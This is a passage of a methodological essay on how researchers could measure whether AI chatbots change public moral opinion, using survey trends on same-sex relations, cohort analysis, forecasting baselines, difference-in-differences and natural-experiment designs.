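An analyst who has gone through that checklist can say that opinion changed, but not that AI changed it. Moral opinion had already changed a great deal before chatbots existed. In 1973, 11% of Americans who gave an opinion told the General Social Survey that sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all". The share had risen to 62% by 2021, then fell to 55% in 2024. The fall came while chatbots were spreading, but whether it suggests an effect of AI depends on what normally moves such a figure, and how far.

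The figures up to 2022 are easy to check against the raw counts in the General Social Survey's *homosex* entry, which give 11% for 1973, 62% for 2021 and 61% for 2022, excluding people without an opinion. Other tabulations differ by a point or two. Demo Memo (2022) reports 61% for 2021, and Baptist News Global cites an analysis by the political scientist Ryan Burge that found 63% for 2022. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) calculated the 2024 figure from NORC's combined data file.

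### What moves an average

*Cohort replacement* is the change in opinion that occurs as older generations die and younger ones enter the adult population, without anyone changing their mind. It can have a large effect when generations disagree. *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality* (Smith, 2011) reports that in 2010, 50% of Americans under 30 but only 18% of those aged 70 and over called homosexual relations "not wrong at all". Ageing, by contrast, changes people's own opinions as they get older, for example when they have children or begin to need care.

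A *period effect* changes people of all ages at about the same time, often because of an event or a signal from party leaders. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld discusses Bill Clinton's promises on gay rights in the 1992 presidential campaign as one possible reason why American attitudes liberalised so fast. In Smith's series, the share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 14% in 1991 to 21% in 1993, after hardly moving for eighteen years. A seven-point change within two or three years can therefore happen without AI.

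People may also react against current policy. Someone who wants the government to spend a certain amount on an issue will answer "too little" under one administration and "too much" under another, even if their preference hasn't changed. Something similar may have happened with abortion. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and Ghenis finds that support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 56% in 2021 to 59% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. But support had already risen from 50% in 2018, so the ruling can't explain the whole change.

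### Why age, period and cohort can't be fully separated

Researchers cannot easily tell how much of a change comes from each of these sources, because age equals the survey year minus the birth year. A 70-year-old surveyed in 2024, for example, must have been born around 1954. Mason and Wolfinger (2001), in *Cohort Analysis*, arrange such data in a table with a row for each age group and a column for each survey year. People born in the same decade lie along a diagonal, so following them over time changes both their age and the survey year.

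The problem is easiest to see in an equation. Suppose ageing by one year changes an answer by *a*, each calendar year changes it by *p*, and being born a year later changes it by *c*:

answer = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Replacing age with survey year minus birth year gives:

answer = (*a* + *p*) × survey year + (*c* − *a*) × birth year

Only the two sums in brackets can be estimated from the data, however many people answer. In an invented example, acceptance of some behaviour rises by 0.6 percentage points a year among people with the same birth year. Within any one survey, it is 0.5 points higher for each later birth year. All three rows below fit these figures equally well.

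| Assumed effect of ageing one year | Implied effect of each calendar year | Implied effect of being born a year later |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

To choose between the rows, a researcher has to assume something about ageing that the survey can't confirm. Reynolds explains in *Local Average Cohort Effects* that the linear trends can't all be identified, but changes in their slopes can. A researcher could therefore recognise a sudden turn in opinion after 2022 as a period effect. If AI instead shifted opinion slightly each year, its influence would be much harder to tell apart from ageing.

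### Firebaugh's decomposition

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh's linear decomposition avoids the problem by splitting change into two parts instead of three. The analyst pools the answers from all survey rounds and fits a regression on survey year and birth year:

answer = constant + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × birth year

In the invented example, *b*₁ is 0.6 and *b*₂ is 0.5. Suppose the rounds run from 2010 to 2020, and the average respondent's birth year rises from 1963 to 1971. It rises by less than ten years because people live longer and the average adult gets older. The change within cohorts is *b*₁ times the change in survey year, or 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The change from replacement is *b*₂ times the change in average birth year, or 0.5 × 8 = 4 points. Together they should roughly equal the actual change in the average, here 10 points. If they don't, the trend probably isn't a straight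 line, and the analyst should split the series where it bends.

The six points still combine ageing with period effects and would include any effect of AI on existing adults. But the method can subtract the change that would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind.

Smith calls the gap between generations a major contributor to the rise in acceptance of same-sex relations, and Smith's figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. In 2010 the youngest and oldest groups were 32 points apart and were born about 53 years apart, a difference of 0.6 points per birth year. The average birth year of adults can't have risen by more than 19 years between 1991 and 2010, since the adult population wasn't getting younger. The replacement of older generations by younger ones could then have added at most 12 points or so, but "not wrong at all" rose by 27, so more than half of the rise must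 have come from people who changed their answers.

In *Sexual morality*, Downey estimates cohort and period effects for four General Social Survey questions, leaving out the effects of ageing. The share calling premarital sex always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to about 20% in 2024. Opinion on this question differed much more by birth cohort than by period. The share was over 70% among people born in 1900 and close to 10% among those born in the 2000s, while the period effect varied by only about 8 points. Same-sex relations had by far the largest period effect of the four questions.

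### Whether adults change their minds for good

If opinions hardly ever change after youth, a lasting shift among existing adults would itself be unusual. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether opinions are that stable with the survey's panels from 2006 to 2014, whose members answered three times over four years. They compared two models of how people answer a repeated question. In the *active updating* model, a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it, and the adjustment carries over to the next interview. In the *settled dispositions* model, a person has a fixed tendency, and events move the answer only temporarily.

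Three interviews are enough to tell the models apart. If someone answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale, the updating model predicts 4 the third time, because the most recent answer is the best guide. The settled model predicts 3, the average of the two, because both answers are equally good evidence of the same tendency. Kiley and Vaisey fitted this equation to 183 questions and scales:

expected third answer = constant + *β* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

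*φ* is 0.5 if everyone has a settled view and approaches 1 if changes of opinion last. *β* measures how predictable people's answers are, and is 0 if they answer at random.

For most questions *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6, and the settled model fitted better for 75 of the 183. The question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape had a *φ* of 0.62, higher than three quarters of the questions. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all those changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey therefore had evidence of lasting change for about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, and the figure did not exceed 5% for any question.

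| Subject | Evidence of lasting change among adults |
|---|---|
| Gay rights | In all six questions |
| Government spending | Among the strongest, though actual spending also changed |
| Religious activity | Among the strongest |
| Party affiliation | Strong at all ages |
| Identity as a liberal or conservative | None after age 30 |
| Gender, family, race, sexual morality, civil liberties, confidence in institutions | None in more than half of the questions on each subject |

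Kiley and Vaisey attribute the exception for gay rights to the attention the subject received and to changes of position by party leaders, including Barack Obama. New habits such as going to church last partly because people make friends there who expect to see them again. Short conversations with a chatbot provide neither public reinforcement nor new friends, which fits the finding that most of their effect fades.

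The study can't rule out a lasting change that moves everybody by the same amount in the same direction, because the constant absorbs the shift and *φ* doesn't change. Kiley and Vaisey found little updating on marijuana legalisation and attribute the change in opinion mainly to cohort replacement. But according to Ghenis, support rose from 48% in 2010 to 68% in 2024. For replacement alone to do that in fourteen years, opinion would have to differ by about 1.4 points for each year of birth, or some 70 points between people born fifty years apart. Some adults must have changed their minds, probably many of them in the same direction. A uniform shift caused by AI would also leave *φ* unchanged. So would homogenization, if everyone moved towards the average but kept their place in the order, because *β* would absorb it.

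Four years is also a short time in an adult life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites evidence from longer panels that attitudes change after major life transitions. Ordinary lasting change is therefore rare over the few years between two survey rounds, but someone comparing 2022 with 2040 should expect more of it.

### The fall in acceptance since 2022

Acceptance of same-sex relations in NORC's survey fell from 61.2% in 2022, the last round before ChatGPT, to 54.7% in 2024, the first round after it. That drop is too large to dismiss as sampling error. If NORC asked about 2,200 people each time and the design effect was 1.5, the drop is 3.6 standard errors. With a design effect of 3, it would still be 2.5 standard errors. Ghenis suggests that the survey's move to the web may have contributed. That could help explain a difference between 2018 and 2021, but NORC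 used the same mixed design in 2022 and 2024.

The choice of starting year matters more. Ghenis also breaks the answers down by party.

| "Not wrong at all" | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57% | 62% | 55% |
| Democrats | 62% | 76% | 71% |
| Independents | 63% | 59% | 57% |
| Republicans | 45% | 43% | 36% |

Between 2021 and 2024, all three groups became less accepting. Between 2018 and 2024, the national figure fell by only two points, but acceptance rose by nine points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans, widening the gap between them from 17 points to 35. The 2021 round had a very low response rate and missed many religious people, which may have exaggerated acceptance that year. The 2024 sample must also have had fewer Democrats or more Republicans than the 2021 sample, because the national figure fell by seven points while the falls within the three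 groups averaged about five.

The most obvious explanation for the recent fall in acceptance of gay and lesbian relations is that Republicans followed their party's leaders. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who call these relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2026, to 35%. It fell by eight points among independents and did not change meaningfully among Democrats. Gallup links the decline to conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. The dispute over transgender people may also have affected views of gay people, since the share of Republicans who find changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes a growing effort in some states to ban same-sex marriage.

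Ghenis also cites research that attributes falling support to a backlash, in which opponents mobilised as LGBTQ people became more visible. A backlash is hard to distinguish from the effect of party cues, because politicians can both lead a backlash and respond to one. To tell them apart, a survey would have to show whether voters or politicians moved first.

Alternatively, the fall may have been temporary. Ghenis points out that NORC collected the 2024 data in a polarised election year and expects the effect to fade. When Gallup's figure dropped in 2023, Downey (2023) argued in *Backlash of Homophobia?* that the drop was probably not a lasting reversal and predicted that the next reading would be substantially higher. But Gallup's figure did not recover, even in 2025, when there was no national election, so election-year politics now looks like a poor explanation for most of the fall in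 that series.

AI isn't a better explanation, because the fall doesn't match the spread of chatbots. Among people aged 65 and over, acceptance in Ghenis's figures fell from 53% in 2021 to 45% in 2024, but according to Pew only 6% of that age group had ever used ChatGPT by 2024. Even if all of those users had stopped giving the accepting answer, the share would have dropped by six points, not eight. Among under-30s, who were seven times as likely to have used ChatGPT, acceptance fell only slightly more, from 79% to 69%. To cause this pattern, AI would have had to influence older people indirectly, and almost as much as it influenced the young.

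A fall in acceptance is also not what one would expect AI to cause, since the most widely used chatbots have usually leaned left in researchers' tests, though perhaps not on sexual morality. Acceptance has fallen before. According to a NORC report, the share calling same-sex relations "always wrong" rose from 66.1% in 1974 to 75.6% in 1987. This doesn't rule out a small effect of AI, but the timing is equally good evidence for anything else that happened between 2022 and 2024. Better evidence would require comparing people who use AI with similar people who don't.

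### Estimating what would have happened anyway

To measure AI's effect on the national average, a researcher needs an estimate of what the average would have been without AI. The simplest method is to carry forward the last value from before AI. Another is to extend the earlier trend as a straight line. A cohort projection holds each generation's views constant, so the average changes only as younger generations replace older ones. The newest method is to ask a language model for a forecast.

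The table applies each method to same-sex relations, using survey data up to 2021. The straight line runs through the 2010 and 2021 figures. The cohort projection uses the age gap in 2021 (79% acceptance among under-30s and 53% among over-65s), which implies that acceptance is about half a percentage point higher for each later year of birth. The projection also assumes that the average birth year rose by 2.5 years.

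| Method | Forecast for 2024 | Amount by which it exceeds the actual 54.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | 62.1% | 7.4 points |
| Cohort projection | 63.4% | 8.7 points |
| Straight line | 67.5% | 12.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14.3 points |

All four methods overestimated acceptance, and those that relied more on the past trend had larger errors. A researcher who attributed the whole difference between the forecast and the survey result to AI would report an effect of 14 points using GPT-4o's forecast, but two points if they assumed acceptance had stayed at its 2018 level of 57%.

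The GPT-4o forecast comes from Ghenis, who wanted to know whether language models could predict future human values, so that developers might take them into account in AI systems. He gave the model percentages for selected years from 1973 to 2021, told it that it was a social scientist in 2021, and asked for a single number for 2024. Its training data ended in October 2023 and NORC began the 2024 interviews in April 2024, so the data can't have included the result. The data may have included the 2022 figure of 61%, which NORC released in May 2023, and news of the drop in Gallup's poll that summer, but the model still forecast a further rise. The actual figure was eleven points below the model's 90% interval of 66% to 72%.

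In a larger test on 16 other questions, Ghenis gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, data up to 2010 and asked it for the 2024 percentages. Its forecasts missed by 6.4 percentage points on average, while assuming no change since 2010 would have missed by 9.2. Ghenis reports that the model predicted the right direction of change for 15 of the 16 questions, but his results show two misses, on the death penalty and liberal identity.

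This advantage is hard to interpret, because the model's training data ran to September 2021. The data could have included the results of every survey round from 2012 to 2018, even though the prompt stopped at 2010. If so, the model was forecasting six years ahead, not fourteen, and its forecasts should be compared with the 2018 values. Ghenis gives 2018 values for five of the questions: premarital sex, abortion for any reason, gun permits, the death penalty and spending on racial issues. Using those values as forecasts for 2024 would have given an average error of 4.6 points, compared with 9.8 for the model. So the model doesn't seem to have made much use of any later results in its training data, at least on these questions. But someone looking for AI's influence would have the recent results, and on these five questions repeating them would have been more accurate than using the model.

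Newer models are more likely to have been trained on the survey results they are asked to forecast. A model trained in 2026 may have been trained on the 2024 results and on articles about why acceptance fell. Its "forecast" for 2024 could then be very accurate but worthless as a counterfactual, because it would include whatever effect AI had. Researchers can avoid this by using a model whose training ended before the period in question, or by having current models forecast survey rounds that are still unpublished.

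### How large a departure counts as abnormal

A gap between forecast and result can be evidence of something unusual only if it is larger than the method's normal errors. In NORC's pre-AI counts on same-sex relations from 2000 to 2018, using each round's figure as the forecast for the next gave an average error of 3.6 points. Adding the average rise of 3.1 points to each forecast would have reduced the average error to 1.7 points, although nobody knew the average rise in advance. In such a steady period, the errors have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.3 points would be unremarkable.

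AI might plausibly have shifted the average by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on this question. Even in the steadiest years, that shift would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary forecast errors. The steady years also end without warning; the same method, applied to 2022, forecasts 64% for 2024 and misses by almost ten points. If typical errors are nearer to six points, as in Ghenis's larger test, a departure from the forecast has to reach about twelve points to stand out.

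Interviewing 100,000 people would make the 2024 figure more precise but would not improve the estimate of what it would have been without AI. Averaging several questions helps less than it would if the forecast errors were independent, because political change moves many answers together. On Ghenis's 16 questions, GPT-3.5's forecasts missed by 6.4 points on average. Independent errors would mostly have cancelled out, but the forecasts were 4.4 points too low on average because they underestimated how far Americans had moved in the liberal direction.

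It is better to choose questions that have been easy to forecast. On questions where Kiley and Vaisey found that people's views are settled, and where generations differ little, the expected change over two years is close to zero, so a uniform shift would be easier to notice. Opposition to the death penalty, for example, was 40% in both 2022 and 2024, and support for gun permits went from 71% to 70%. Same-sex relations is one of the worst subjects for detecting a small effect of AI because its trend has been one of the most dramatic.

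### Expected changes that fail to come

AI might influence opinion without changing survey results. If generational replacement alone would have raised acceptance of a practice from 62% to 63.3%, but chatbots lowered it by 1.3 points, surveys taken before and after would both show 62%. Researchers could detect the effect only by comparing the later survey with a cohort projection, and only if that projection were accurate to within a point.

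Chatbots could slow changes in moral opinion without favouring either side of a question. They learn from text that people wrote in the past, so their answers might make users slower to adopt new views. Any slowdown would be largest on questions where young people's views had been moving away from those of older people.

But ordinary causes often keep expected changes from happening. Cohort projections assume that new adults will resemble the young adults of a few years earlier, which may not be true. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* reports that support for laws against discrimination gradually fell from 80% in 2015 to 70% in 2025 among Americans aged 18 to 29, while it rose from 61% to 74% among those aged 65 and over. A researcher in 2015 would have expected generational replacement to keep raising support for decades, but by 2025 the young were slightly less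 supportive than the old. PRRI attributes the decline among the young largely to young Republicans. The two age groups also became much more alike, so an analyst who looked only at the gap between generations could mistake this for homogenization by AI.

The best protection is to publish a forecast of opinion without AI before the survey results. For acceptance of same-sex relations in the 2026 round, carrying the last value forward gives 55%, and generational replacement might add a point. A return to the pace of 2000 to 2018 gives 58%. Ghenis's long-term forecasts with GPT-4o give 66% by 2030, which would mean about 59% in 2026 if the rise were even. If acceptance falls again by as much as it did between 2022 and 2024, the result will be 48%. The highest and lowest forecasts are eleven points apart, about seven times the shift that AI might plausibly cause.

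## Tying a change in opinion to AI use

No forecast of a national average is accurate enough to reveal a shift of a point or two, so researchers have to compare people within the country to detect AI's influence. A court ruling or a party leader's change of position reaches people whether or not they use AI, so if opinion has moved most among the heaviest users, AI becomes a more plausible cause. But heavy users differ from other people in many ways, and research designs vary mainly in how well they rule out those differences as the cause. Every design needs a measure of each person's exposure to AI.

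### Measuring exposure

Research on air pollution distinguishes *ambient exposure*, the concentration of pollutants in the air that everyone in a place shares, from *personal exposure*, the amount one individual takes in. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI and health, but the distinction works equally well for opinions. Personal exposure to AI is a person's own use, such as asking a chatbot for advice or writing with one. Ambient exposure comes from systems that people didn't choose, such as those that rank their news, and from relatives, doctors and others who use AI.

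The number of Americans who count as exposed to AI depends heavily on how exposure is defined. The table combines Pew's February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a poll that Metaxa and Engler cite, and a NORC survey of 1,163 adults that Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* presents.

| Definition of exposure | Share of US adults | Source |
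|---|---|---|
| Reads AI summaries in search results | 60% | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| Uses generative AI for at least one personal purpose | 57% | NORC survey, 2025 |
| Uses a chatbot | 49% | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| Has used AI to understand politics, at least rarely | 39% | Poll cited by Metaxa and Engler, March 2026 |
| Uses a chatbot daily | About 25% | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
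| Gets news from a chatbot | 13% | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| Uses a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections | 8% | Pew Research Center, October 2026 |

Defining AI use too broadly hides an effect. If AI shifts opinion by 0.1 standard deviations among the 8% of people who ask it about elections, and nobody else, the average shift among all chatbot users is about 0.016. But counting only political conversations would be too narrow for a study of moral opinion. In experiments, summaries of historical events and conversations about strangers' relationship dilemmas also shifted what people said they believed or valued.

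Parikh and colleagues therefore want surveys to record each person's access to AI, which tools they use, how often, for what purposes, and how much they depend on them. Asking people is a practical start, but people misjudge their own digital habits, so the paper suggests checking their answers against usage data from their phones. AI companies' logs are more exact, but they don't include non-users for comparison.

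AI also reaches non-users, so they are a contaminated control group. Six in ten adults read AI search summaries and 49% use chatbots, so at least one in ten reads the summaries without using a chatbot. Suppose AI has moved users' average opinion by 0.06 standard deviations and non-users' by 0.02, through what they read and hear from others. The difference between the two groups is 0.04. If half the population uses AI, a researcher who assumes that non-users were unaffected will estimate the national shift at 0.02, half its true size.

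Nor do all users receive the same treatment, as Parikh and colleagues point out, because chatbots adapt to each person.

### Comparing users with non-users

The simplest design is to ask people about their AI use and their opinions in one survey, then compare users with non-users. It is the weakest design because people choose whether to use AI. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 US residents in two waves over a year. Language model use was more common among men, younger people, college graduates, people with higher incomes, those who leaned Democratic, and those with above-median cognitive ability and openness to new experience. Several of these characteristics tend to go with liberal moral views whether or not people use AI.

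Adjusting for characteristics that a survey measures can weaken or reverse an apparent link between AI use and politics. *The Politics of AI* found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in Gallup's panel of American workers reported frequent AI use in early 2026. The gap was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for education, and it reversed when they also adjusted for occupation and industry. The unadjusted gap is therefore weak evidence that AI influenced workers' politics.

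They could do this because the panel recorded people's education and jobs. AI users and non-users of the same age, education and income may still differ in openness to experience, which opinion surveys rarely measure. Opinions can also affect AI use, for example if people who think AI is immoral avoid it.

The typical user also changes as AI spreads. In 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, but by 2026 Pew Research Center found almost no gap. It also found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used them. An analyst who assumes that users in 2026 resemble the early adopters of 2023 will adjust for the wrong differences between users and non-users.

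### Difference in differences

A baseline from before AI lets researchers subtract the gap that already existed between the two groups. The method is called *difference in differences*:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

In an invented example, people rate how acceptable a behaviour is from 1 to 5, and the table gives the averages.

| | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
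|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 3.4 | 3.6 | +0.2 |
| Non-users | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.1 |

In 2026 users are 0.5 points more accepting than non-users, but the gap was already 0.4 points in 2022. The estimated effect of AI is therefore the 0.1-point increase in the gap.

This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is called the *parallel-trends assumption*. The groups may start at different levels. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI after 2022, but earlier rounds can show whether the groups were already changing at different rates. Suppose that in 2018 the future users averaged 3.2 and the others 2.9. Then users were already rising by 0.2 points every four years and non-users by 0.1, and the whole estimated effect would be the continuation of a trend that began before ChatGPT.

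The most worrying error is mistaking an existing trend for an effect of AI. Early adopters of AI were younger and better educated than other people, and on many moral questions such people were already changing their minds faster. Unless a study shows that the opinions of adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel over several survey rounds before AI, a later divergence is weak evidence that AI had an effect.

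With repeated cross-sections, researchers also can't tell which respondents in 2022 later became AI users, so they have to compare groups with high and low use. For example, according to Ghenis's figures, acceptance of same-sex relations fell by ten points among Americans under 30 between 2021 and 2024 and by eight points among those aged 65 and over, a difference in differences of −2 points. The gap in ChatGPT use between the two age groups was 37 percentage points in 2024, according to Pew. Dividing −2 by 0.37 gives an estimate that using ChatGPT lowers acceptance by about five percentage points.

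That two-point difference can't show whether AI changed opinion. If each age group had about 400 respondents per round, the margin of error on the difference would be about eleven points. The two groups' trends were not parallel either. In PRRI's surveys, support for laws against anti-LGBTQ discrimination had been falling among the young and rising among the old since 2015. The membership of the under-30 group also changed between 2021 and 2024, as some people turned 30 and new adults replaced them.

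### Panels that begin before adoption

A panel follows the same people over time, so researchers can look back at the earlier answers of those who later took up AI. They can pair each of these people with someone of similar age and education who gave the same answers before but didn't take up AI. With two or more interviews from before AI, they can also match people whose opinions were moving in the same direction. The American National Election Studies panel has interviews from 2016, 2020 and 2024, so researchers could use it for this comparison if they knew which members used AI.

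Frequent interviews also help show whether people's opinions began to change before they first used a chatbot, in which case the chatbot didn't start the change. Angrisani and colleagues have tracked AI use in a representative panel, and adding moral questions to such a survey would probably cost less than recruiting a new panel.

Panels can still mislead when one event changes both AI use and opinion. An 18-year-old who leaves home for university may start using ChatGPT and adopt her new friends' views in the same term. Matching her with someone who gave the same answers at 17 but stayed at home does not remove the influence of the friends. A new job can have the same effect. Researchers can compare students with other students, but only if they asked panel members about such events.

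Non-users will also become a less typical comparison group. About seven in ten people who don't use chatbots told Pew Research Center that they were unlikely to start within a year, so there will be non-users to study for some time. But two thirds of Americans under 30 already use chatbots, and people who avoid AI when most of their friends use it may have unusual opinions on other subjects too.

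### Natural experiments

In a *natural experiment*, something outside people's control changes their exposure. The best-known precedent from the media is *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan. Fox News, a conservative American channel, launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies had added it in about 20% of American towns. *The Fox News Effect* compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that received the channel than in those that didn't.

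The cable companies did not choose towns at random, but after DellaVigna and Kaplan adjusted for the towns' demographics and cable systems, the channel's availability looked largely unrelated to local politics. They also checked whether the towns that later received Fox News had already been turning Republican before it launched, and found no sign of this. Many comparisons of AI users would probably fail this kind of check.

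ChatGPT's release allows no such comparison because OpenAI made it available in most of the world on the same day. DellaVigna and Kaplan could also use election results, which cover every vote and so have no sampling error. A survey of a few thousand people would have missed a shift of half a point. Referendums on abortion or the death penalty are the closest equivalent for moral opinion, but few places vote on the same question before and after a new technology arrives.

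Some other AI products spread in stages. Google introduced AI summaries in its American search results in May 2024 and in other countries later, and employers and universities have bought chatbot licences at different times. Search summaries are particularly useful here because people receive them without asking. But countries differ in many ways besides when they got the summaries, and wealthier universities may buy licences first.

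Researchers can also study periods when a government ban or an outage cuts off access to AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. A researcher could compare Italian opinion in those weeks with opinion in Spain or France. However, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports that Italians used tools to get around the block, and that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The change in average opinion could also be very small. If a tenth of Italian adults had been using ChatGPT and the block had removed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations from each of them, the national average would have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations.

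Outages last hours, which is far too short to change a moral opinion measurably, but they could help detect AI-written survey answers. If free-text answers to an online survey become more varied whenever ChatGPT is down, some respondents have probably been using it to write them.

Updates to a chatbot look more promising, because they can change its slant while its users stay mostly the same. ZME Science's *ChatGPT Seems To Be Shifting to the Right* describes a study that collected over 3,000 answers to a political test from different versions of the models behind ChatGPT. The version labelled 0613 was firmly on the libertarian left, and those labelled 1106 were further right, though still left of centre. If such a change influences people, ChatGPT users' opinions should move right relative to those of people who use other chatbots. The ChatGPT users' youth and education can't explain a shift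 at that moment, because they were also young and educated before the update.

However, news events can affect both the chatbot and its users. The measurements Metaxa and Engler collected suggest that GPT-4.1 may have refused questions about Israel much more often in August 2025, amid attacks on Gaza. Anyone who found a change in users' opinions of Israel that month would have to separate the effect of the refusals from that of the war. Users may also switch to a competitor if they dislike an update, and those who leave will not be a random selection.

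### The nearest study so far

A search in late 2026 found no study that ties AI use to a change of opinion in a national survey or panel. The closest match, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), uses comments on Reddit. It treats ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment and compares millions of comments from before and after the release in the site's largest political forum. It scores each comment as liberal or conservative by how closely its words and phrases match each side's speeches in the 2021 Congressional Record.

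After the release, liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments became more conservative. The average change was large enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% on their own side. Authors near the centre moved slightly left. Comments also became less toxic and less hostile.

Polarization increased mostly among people who commented less often. After ChatGPT's release, their comments showed more signs of AI assistance, such as greater length and more predictable wording. This pattern is expected if AI caused the change. Regression to the mean can't explain the increase, because it would have brought both sides' scores closer to the centre. Wang and colleagues also ran several tests that make the 2022 midterm elections an unlikely cause, although they took place only three weeks before the release.

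The study is better evidence about what appears on Reddit than about what its users believe. Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to AI-assisted comments echoing the post they reply to. A comment that a chatbot wrote for someone can be more partisan than the answer that person would give a pollster. AI-written prose may also resemble congressional speeches more than ordinary Reddit comments do, and so could be scored as more partisan for the same opinion. Because ChatGPT became available to everyone on the forum at once, the study had no group without access to it.

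### Randomising use over months

The most reliable design assigns AI use at random, as in the laboratory, but lets people use it in their own way for months. Researchers can't force anyone to use a chatbot, so they might give a random half of their participants a free subscription and compare the two halves afterwards. Some people will ignore the offer, and some in the other half will use AI anyway. To correct for this, researchers divide:

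effect of use = difference in average opinion / difference in the share using AI

Suppose 60% of the people with the offer use a chatbot regularly, compared with 40% of those without it, and the average opinion of the group with the offer moves 0.02 standard deviations further. Dividing by the difference in use gives an estimated effect of regular use of 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. This estimate applies to people who use AI because of the offer, and not necessarily to those who would have used it anyway or who never will. Detecting a shift of 0.02 would require about 20,000 people in each half, even with opinions measured beforehand. Researchers can reduce that number by recruiting only non-users who are willing to start.

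The alternative is to pay users to stop. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users ended up with less polarized views on policy than the control group and knew less about the news.

An experiment that withdraws AI from participants can detect only influence that depends on continued use. If a chatbot changed someone's mind about euthanasia in 2024 and the change lasted, taking the chatbot away in 2026 will not reverse it, and the experiment will show no effect. Participants who stop using chatbots also still read AI search summaries and other people's AI-assisted writing. A null result would therefore not show that AI has left opinion unchanged.

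*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 adults to test whether regular chatbot use shifts political attitudes, and whether instructing the chatbot to give balanced perspectives makes a difference. It argues that nobody has adequately tested this with ordinary use over a politically meaningful period. With 300 people in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only shifts larger than about 0.16 standard deviations. It could therefore show whether daily influence adds up to a large shift, but it has too few people to reliably detect the small lasting effect that the persuasion experiments suggest.

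### The question-by-question test

Researchers who can't randomise AI use can compare how opinions change across a survey's questions. If AI is the cause, opinions should move most on questions where chatbots' answers favour one side, towards that side, and among the people who use chatbots most. On similar questions where chatbots' answers favour neither side, heavy users' opinions should change no more than anyone else's. This table illustrates the expected pattern with invented numbers. Changes are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean movement towards agreeing.

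| Chatbots' usual answer | Change among heavy users | Change among non-users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| No side | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Disagree | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Subtracting the change among non-users removes changes that affected everyone equally. The middle row is a check on the parallel-trends assumption. If heavy users had simply become more likely to agree with any statement, the difference would be +0.05 in all three rows.

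The comparison questions should differ from the others only in how chatbots answer them. Before AI, both sets should have had similar averages, trends, and gaps between generations and parties. Same-sex relations, on which opinion has moved a lot for decades, would be a poor match for the death penalty, on which opinion has hardly moved since 2022.

A political trend among heavy users could produce the same pattern as AI. Chatbots mostly give liberal answers in tests, and young graduates may be becoming more liberal for other reasons. The most informative questions are therefore those on which chatbots don't give the usual liberal answer. Research that Nehring and colleagues cite suggests religion may be one such subject. If heavy users had become more liberal on taxes but more conservative on religion, a general liberal trend would not explain the change well.

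Researchers could use experiments, rather than the chatbots' positions, to predict which opinions will move. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how conversations with language models changed people's beliefs on 65 policy questions. The effects were similar whichever model people talked to, so an analyst may not need to know which chatbot each survey respondent uses. But the changes resembled those in deliberative polls, whose participants learn about an issue before answering again. If survey answers later moved in the directions the experiment predicts, AI use might be the cause, or people might have become better informed in some other way. Deliberative polls brought supporters of different parties closer together, while the study found no evidence that conversations with the models did, so the gap between parties might help distinguish the two explanations.

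Cause and effect could also run the other way. Companies train chatbots on recent text, which may reflect a change of opinion already under way. If a chatbot's answers reflect this change too, they will appear to predict it. To rule this out, researchers need to know how the chatbot answered before opinion moved.

### Keeping a record of chatbots' answers

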